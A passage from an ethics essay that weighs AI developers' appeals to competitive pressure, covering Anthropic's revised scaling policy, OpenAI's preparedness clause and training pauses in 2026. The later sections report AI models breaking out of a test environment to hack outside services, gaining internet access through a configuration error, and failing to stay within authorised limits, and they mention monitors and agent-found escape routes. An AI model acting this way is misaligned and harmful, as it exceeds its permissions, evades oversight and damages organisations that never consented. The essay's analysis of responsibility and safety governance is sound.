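The third also follows from Korsgaard's account. If the ideal has become a goal, a company that departs from it and does nothing to make another departure less likely no longer has that goal.

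Critics could object that this makes things too easy for the company. It could release a model early, express deep regret, publish a thoughtful essay about the dilemma, and do the same thing four months later. The regret may even help its leaders continue, because it makes them seem more conscientious than rivals who say nothing. Walzer's leader could likewise come to enjoy seeing himself as a tragic figure.

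Regret comes after the decision, though, so it can't help justify it. The developer must first show that the release was permissible or excusable on grounds other than how its leaders feel about it. If it can't, it owes the public an admission of fault and shouldn't describe the release as a tragic choice.

Even when a release was justified, we can judge the developer's regret by what the developer gives up as a result. Suppose a man blocks his neighbour's drive every morning and leaves a note of apology on her windscreen. She might accept the first note, but by the fifth morning she will reasonably want him to park somewhere else. A developer that sincerely regrets a release should be able to point to money it has paid out, a release it has delayed or a pressure it has reduced since the last time. Saying nothing would be no better than an empty apology, because the public would lose the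 information the apology contained.

### Full responsibility in a nonideal environment

Anthropic has applied the idea of nonideal conditions to itself. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants its AI model Claude to have and which it uses to train the model. Anthropic says there that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It says its efforts to do right by Claude and everyone else are "importantly structured by this nonideal environment", and lists competition among the causes. It adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

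A person can accept full responsibility and also plead circumstances without contradicting herself, if her plea is about the options she had and not about her choice among them. Suppose a doctor in a field hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. She can say that she didn't cause the shortage and still answer fully for which patient she chose. If she says instead that she was too exhausted to think, she is asking us to hold her less responsible for the choice itself.

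Brink and Nelkin's formula, in which deserved blame is wrongdoing multiplied by responsibility, makes the same distinction. Having only bad options can reduce the wrongdoing, because an act may be less wrong when every alternative was worse. Accepting full responsibility means leaving responsibility at 1. So Anthropic may argue that competition left it only bad options, but it can't consistently add that the pressure was more than its leaders could be expected to resist, because that would lower its responsibility.

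Full responsibility also covers the consequences of the choice. Kant held liars responsible even for consequences they couldn't foresee. Korsgaard's explanation is that a liar takes from others the share of the decision that honest dealing would have left them, and so makes the results his own. Similarly, a developer that hides that tests are missing can't later share the blame with customers who chose to use the model.

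The apology in Anthropic's passage is narrow. It is addressed to Claude, not the public, and depends on whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for its own sake. Anthropic apologises "to whatever extent we are contributing unnecessarily to those costs". That covers ordinary fault but not moral remainder, which is what someone owes for costs that were necessary. So if competition really did leave Anthropic no better option, the apology does not cover the costs that followed.

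Anthropic has done some things that resemble repair. It has committed to preserving the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every model it has released, except in extreme cases, such as when the law requires it to delete them. It could then revive a retired model if it later decided that was right. This keeps repair possible while nobody knows whether there is anyone to compensate. By contrast, we already know that the interests of people harmed by a cyberattack matter.

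The defense that someone had no better option can be weaker if they are at fault for the lack of options, as when a doctor has only one ventilator because he sold the hospital's second one the month before. Anthropic describes its decision to build frontier models as a "calculated bet" that careful developers should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming anyway. Its own models are part of the competition it cites. Anthropic could strengthen its defense by saying which decisions it would have made differently without rivals.

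## The tests applied to decisions of AI companies

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause its work if it could not make its models safe enough, explaining that it did so partly because other developers might carry on. OpenAI had given itself a narrower freedom of the same kind in April 2025. Yet in the second half of 2026 both companies stopped some of their work for days or weeks at a time, which weakens the claim that competition leaves them no choice.

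Six questions, taken from the philosophers and courts discussed so far, help to judge such decisions:

1. Who is pleading: the company, its chief executive, its board or an employee?
2. What would the pleader, or anyone else, have lost by holding back?
3. What acceptable alternatives did the pleader have?
4. Was the pressure the actual reason for the decision?
5. Was the pleader at fault for bringing the pressure about?
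6. Who bore the risk, and did they have any say?

How much each answer matters depends on whether a leader is offering a justification or an excuse. If she says she chose the better outcome, she needs evidence of what the public would have lost otherwise, and her company's own losses count for little. If she asks to be excused, her own loss matters a great deal. The excuse fails if the pressure wasn't why she acted, though a justification can still hold in that case.

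### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, with the safeguards a model would need before Anthropic went further. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

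Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February without that pledge. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, but it now presents many stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could make AI advance twice as fast as it did from 2018 to 2024, in two situations:

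- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- **All its rivals are careful.** It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

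Anthropic's main reason is that one developer can't keep the world safe by pausing alone. It argues that if careful companies stopped and others didn't, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds three difficulties with the old policy: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research institute RAND had judged that the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community.

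Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because admitting it could force the company to pause.

Most of Anthropic's argument is justification. The company fears a loss to the public if a worse developer wins the race and less safety research is done, and it does not say that a pause would have ruined it. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reports. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It therefore can't claim an emergency, and like the captain with a storm on the horizon, it had time to consider other options.

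Williams and Freund describe three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the pledge and paused when the pledge required it. It could have kept the pledge and used an escape clause. In later versions of the old policy, this clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was passing or about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. The third option, which they think was best, was to drop the pledge and explain why. They also mention less demanding promises Anthropic could have added, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a model above a certain level.

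The escape clause helps Anthropic, because a company that promises to wait unless a rival races ahead does not break its word by continuing after one does. But Williams and Freund point out that many people took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Anyone who joined or trusted the company because they believed the pledge was binding has a complaint about the impression it gave.

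Replacing the clause also changed what happens when Anthropic can't tell whether its closest rival has adequate safeguards. Under the earlier policy, that uncertainty gave it no ground for using the escape clause, so the pledge stayed in force. Under version 3.0, it must delay only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that all its rivals are careful, so it can continue despite the uncertainty. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If even one rival is careless, Anthropic doesn't have to match the careful ones.

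Anthropic's own account counts against it on the test of prior fault. It writes that it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would have stepped in by then. It therefore can't say it didn't foresee the difficulty. It knowingly made a promise that it might be able to keep only by pausing, then withdrew the promise when a damaging pause began to look likely.

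According to Semafor, someone at Anthropic compared the old approach to tying oneself to the mast. Odysseus knew which danger he was sailing towards and that it would soon be behind him, whereas Anthropic had to choose its commitments years ahead, for dangers it could barely describe. A rigid promise made with so little knowledge can force a company into the wrong precaution. But a promise that the company can drop when it wants to, as the danger approaches, gives it little protection against its own later judgment.

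On the most favourable reading, Anthropic replaced a promise it did not expect to keep with more modest ones it could keep, said so openly, and lowered none of its current safeguards. If it goes ahead partly because rivals are creating the same danger anyway, it must publish a report that compares it with those rivals and describes what it did to seek regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These requirements partly meet Heath's demand that firms lobby for common rules, and partly address Coleridge's worry about people who judge for themselves whether they acted out of necessity.

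A critic can answer that Anthropic still writes these reports itself, and has promised outside review only for highly capable models whose reports it has heavily redacted. Anthropic's reasoning also gives all other developers an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would help bring about the situation it fears. Bradley and Saad objected to self-fulfilling arguments of this kind. Williams and Freund argue that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should be pressing for it harder than Anthropic was, though they grant that the politics were difficult.

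No rival had yet forced Anthropic to change the policy in February, so the case for changing it then depends on whether the old pledge was already doing harm. If fear of triggering a pause was making Anthropic less honest about what its models could do, removing the pledge was reasonable, whatever its rivals were doing. If not, Anthropic gave up a restraint before it had to. The public evidence is mixed. In May 2025, when Anthropic wasn't sure whether its models had crossed an earlier threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. But it says those safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so the episode doesn't show how honest it would have been if the result were a long pause.

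Changing the policy did not in itself expose anyone to a dangerous model. If Anthropic later releases a model that fails its own industry-wide standard, it will need evidence about its rivals at that time. It will also have to judge itself by a later version of the policy, since it had issued three more by 26 May 2026.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that significantly increases such a risk counts as High and needs strong safeguards before release. A model that creates a new kind of threat counts as Critical and needs them during development as well.

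When it announced the framework in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It set itself four conditions:

1. It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed.
2. It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It would check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
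4. It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

Critics of the framework picked out this clause, as Fortune (2025) reported.

OpenAI can defend the clause with the example of the corrupted testing laboratory. A precaution that no longer protects anyone has little value, and if criminals can get the same help from a rival's model, refusing them may only send them to that rival. The clause also covers only what Kavka called defensive violations, because a rival has to act first. By requiring a public acknowledgement, OpenAI gives up the option of quietly lowering its standards.

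The conditions still allow a company to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a rival releases a model that stops only 50%. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 60% and still be the more careful company. The share of attempts that succeed on its model would rise from 5% to 40%, an eightfold increase. If the two models are equally good at cyberattacks, criminals may gain little from this change. If OpenAI's model is better at finding flaws in software, they gain help that the rival's model doesn't offer.

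The word "meaningfully" also allows for Glover's size illusion. If five developers each made an adjustment that added five expected deaths, the total would be twenty-five, but each could report that its own change made no meaningful difference. If all of them adopted the clause, one careless company could lead the rest to lower their standards to slightly above its own.

None of the four conditions requires OpenAI to show that it would lose anything by keeping its safeguards, so it could meet all of them while earning record profits. The clause therefore can't support an excuse, because OpenAI can be excused for avoiding a sacrifice only if it faced one. OpenAI also doesn't include a condition from Anthropic's old escape clause, which was to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

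Responsibility for using the clause would fall mainly on OpenAI's leaders. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, but the leaders can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. An adviser who argued against an adjustment would deserve much less blame than the executives who overruled her.

It is unclear whether the clause still applies. In August 2026 OpenAI was still classifying models under the framework and said it would revise the framework, but the statement didn't mention the clause or report that OpenAI had ever used it. That summer OpenAI tightened its requirements rather than loosening them, after its own models had caused harm. If OpenAI uses the clause, the adjustment will be defensible only if the weaker safeguards let attackers do nothing they couldn't already do with the rival's model. OpenAI should let outsiders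 check that, because it has a financial interest in the answer.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, OpenAI said it had afterwards paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued.

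OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October, so the pause began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a misprint.

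During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters report of 28 September that cited the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic also held back some work. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Rojas reported that by the end of November the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

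These decisions show that a frontier developer can stop by itself. No law forced OpenAI to pause in August, and it says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays". It also accepted a continuing expense that a rival can avoid by not monitoring its models. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it uses to run the models it monitors.

The shelved release is the closest real counterpart to the eight-week case. OpenAI had a model and a planned date, found a problem in testing, and chose to wait. That choice is useful evidence about what its leaders can do. But the name GPT-6.1 suggests the model was an update, and a company with a similar model already on sale loses less by postponing an update than a start-up does by postponing its only product.

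The pauses may reveal little about how the companies behave under ordinary pressure. OpenAI stopped in August because its own models had attacked other companies, and the attacks exposed it to lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own systems. Like Brink and Nelkin's agoraphobic man fleeing a fire, a company that stops after a disaster hasn't shown that it could stop for an ordinary reason, such as doubts among its safety staff. The shelved release is better evidence of that ability, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the model had reached the public.

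The pauses were also short and partial. OpenAI stopped twice for a total of 25 days, less than half of the eight weeks in the invented case, and continued some work during the first pause. Its largest run stayed on hold for longer, but a company can postpone one run while it makes progress on others. Anthropic, its closest rival, was also holding back some of its work that summer.

We can't estimate the harm a long pause would do to a company by multiplying the harm from a short one. If rivals release a better model every four months, a company that pauses for two weeks may not fall behind by any models, but one that pauses for a year falls behind by three. Customers who would wait two weeks might leave during a longer pause, and so might researchers. A developer can therefore consistently say that it could withstand the pauses of 2026 but not a year-long pause on its own. Unless something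 has changed since then, though, it can't claim that another two weeks would have been too much.

A company that pauses is using its freedom to hold back, so it doesn't need to excuse the pause, but it does need to defend its decisions before and after. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous and did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. Limiting monitoring in this way may have been reasonable or careless, but competitive pressure can't excuse it because OpenAI doesn't give that as the reason.

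OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in its hacking abilities. It kept many kinds of work on Astra paused but let some training continue where it met the new security requirements. OpenAI could argue that those requirements were the specified safeguards, though a critic could answer that it was still building them. Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule depends on whether it had settled what a Critical standard required before it let training continue.

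The restart on 1 October also needs a defence. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access, and that it announced the restart on Friday 23 October, more than three weeks later. OpenAI had first set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. They found several, including previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI repaired them before it resumed, which is a much better defence than a promise to be careful.

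But OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that its agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a capable agent might still find a difficult one. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, according to NDTV. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Those organisations never agreed to take part in its research, and they would bear much of the harm if the repairs failed.

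The restart was justified if the evidence available on 1 October gave good reason to think that an agent could no longer reach other people's systems unnoticed. If the outside evaluators had already reported serious flaws by then and OpenAI hadn't fixed them, it resumed too early, and it would need to explain what would have been lost by waiting another week. Knowing when OpenAI learned of those flaws would help settle this.

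### Chief executive, board and employee

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports his view that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

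Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares in the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and with his training he could expect to find other work, so he gave up something valuable but kept a reasonable life. Ivan, the engineer who would have lost his visa and his home, could far more plausibly claim that he had no acceptable alternative. Coxon's resignation is evidence that some well-paid researchers can refuse to take part, but it would be unfair to use it against someone in Ivan's position.

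Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This is consistent with his public charge that neither company is acting responsibly, because a man can drive attentively in an illegal street race and still be wrong to take part. Coxon objects to private companies gambling with everyone's lives, and he expects that people under pressure to race will start to "cut corners".

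Anthropic can cite Coxon's admission in its defense, since he had little reason to flatter the company. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Anthropic has also said it is taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict. The critic's most damaging evidence comes from Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic. He replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger added that today's models don't threaten human extinction, so his reply does little to condemn what Anthropic has already released, but it makes the company's next few steps much harder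 to defend.

Stanciuc reads Coxon and Hubinger as giving opposite answers to the argument that stopping would leave frontier development to someone less worried. But the difference in their work affects the argument. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so if his departure slowed that work at all, it slowed the race. Hubinger tries to make models safer. His job is also more like the one offered to George, the chemist in Williams's example, because only one person at Anthropic will hold it. If he left, someone less able or less frank might replace him.

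Coxon's decision to leave was plainly permissible, even if Anthropic replaced him within a week, because nobody has to spend his working life on something he believes may kill everyone. Whether his former colleagues may stay depends on what each of them does there. An alignment researcher can defend staying if her work makes the models safer and her objections can still delay a model. She loses that defence if managers ignore her findings and use her name to reassure the public. A pretraining researcher has to argue that the world is safer with Anthropic ahead of its competitors, which is much harder to establish. Coxon did pretraining work himself for three years and can't claim he was forced to, though what he owes for it depends on what he believed at the time.

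A chief executive who says she had no choice may mean that she couldn't stop the company from racing, or that she couldn't stop taking part herself. The second claim is almost never true, because she can resign, as Coxon did, and usually has far more money to live on than Coxon had. The first may be true if the board would replace her at once. But then her reason for staying has to be that she does more good than her successor would, and that claim needs the same evidence as any other replacement argument.

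In Anthropic's case, nothing public suggests such a conflict. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Amodei and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of TIME's report, so neither can shift responsibility for the change to the other. An engineer who had argued against the change and lost would bear little of the blame, though she would still have to decide whether to work under the new policy.

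Companies can also give employees enough power to make such pleas unnecessary. Under OpenAI's new monitoring, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An engineer on duty who lets a suspicious run continue can no longer say that stopping it was somebody else's decision. But if her manager has threatened to fire her for pausing an important run, most of the blame belongs to the manager and to any executive or director who knew of the threat and did nothing about it.
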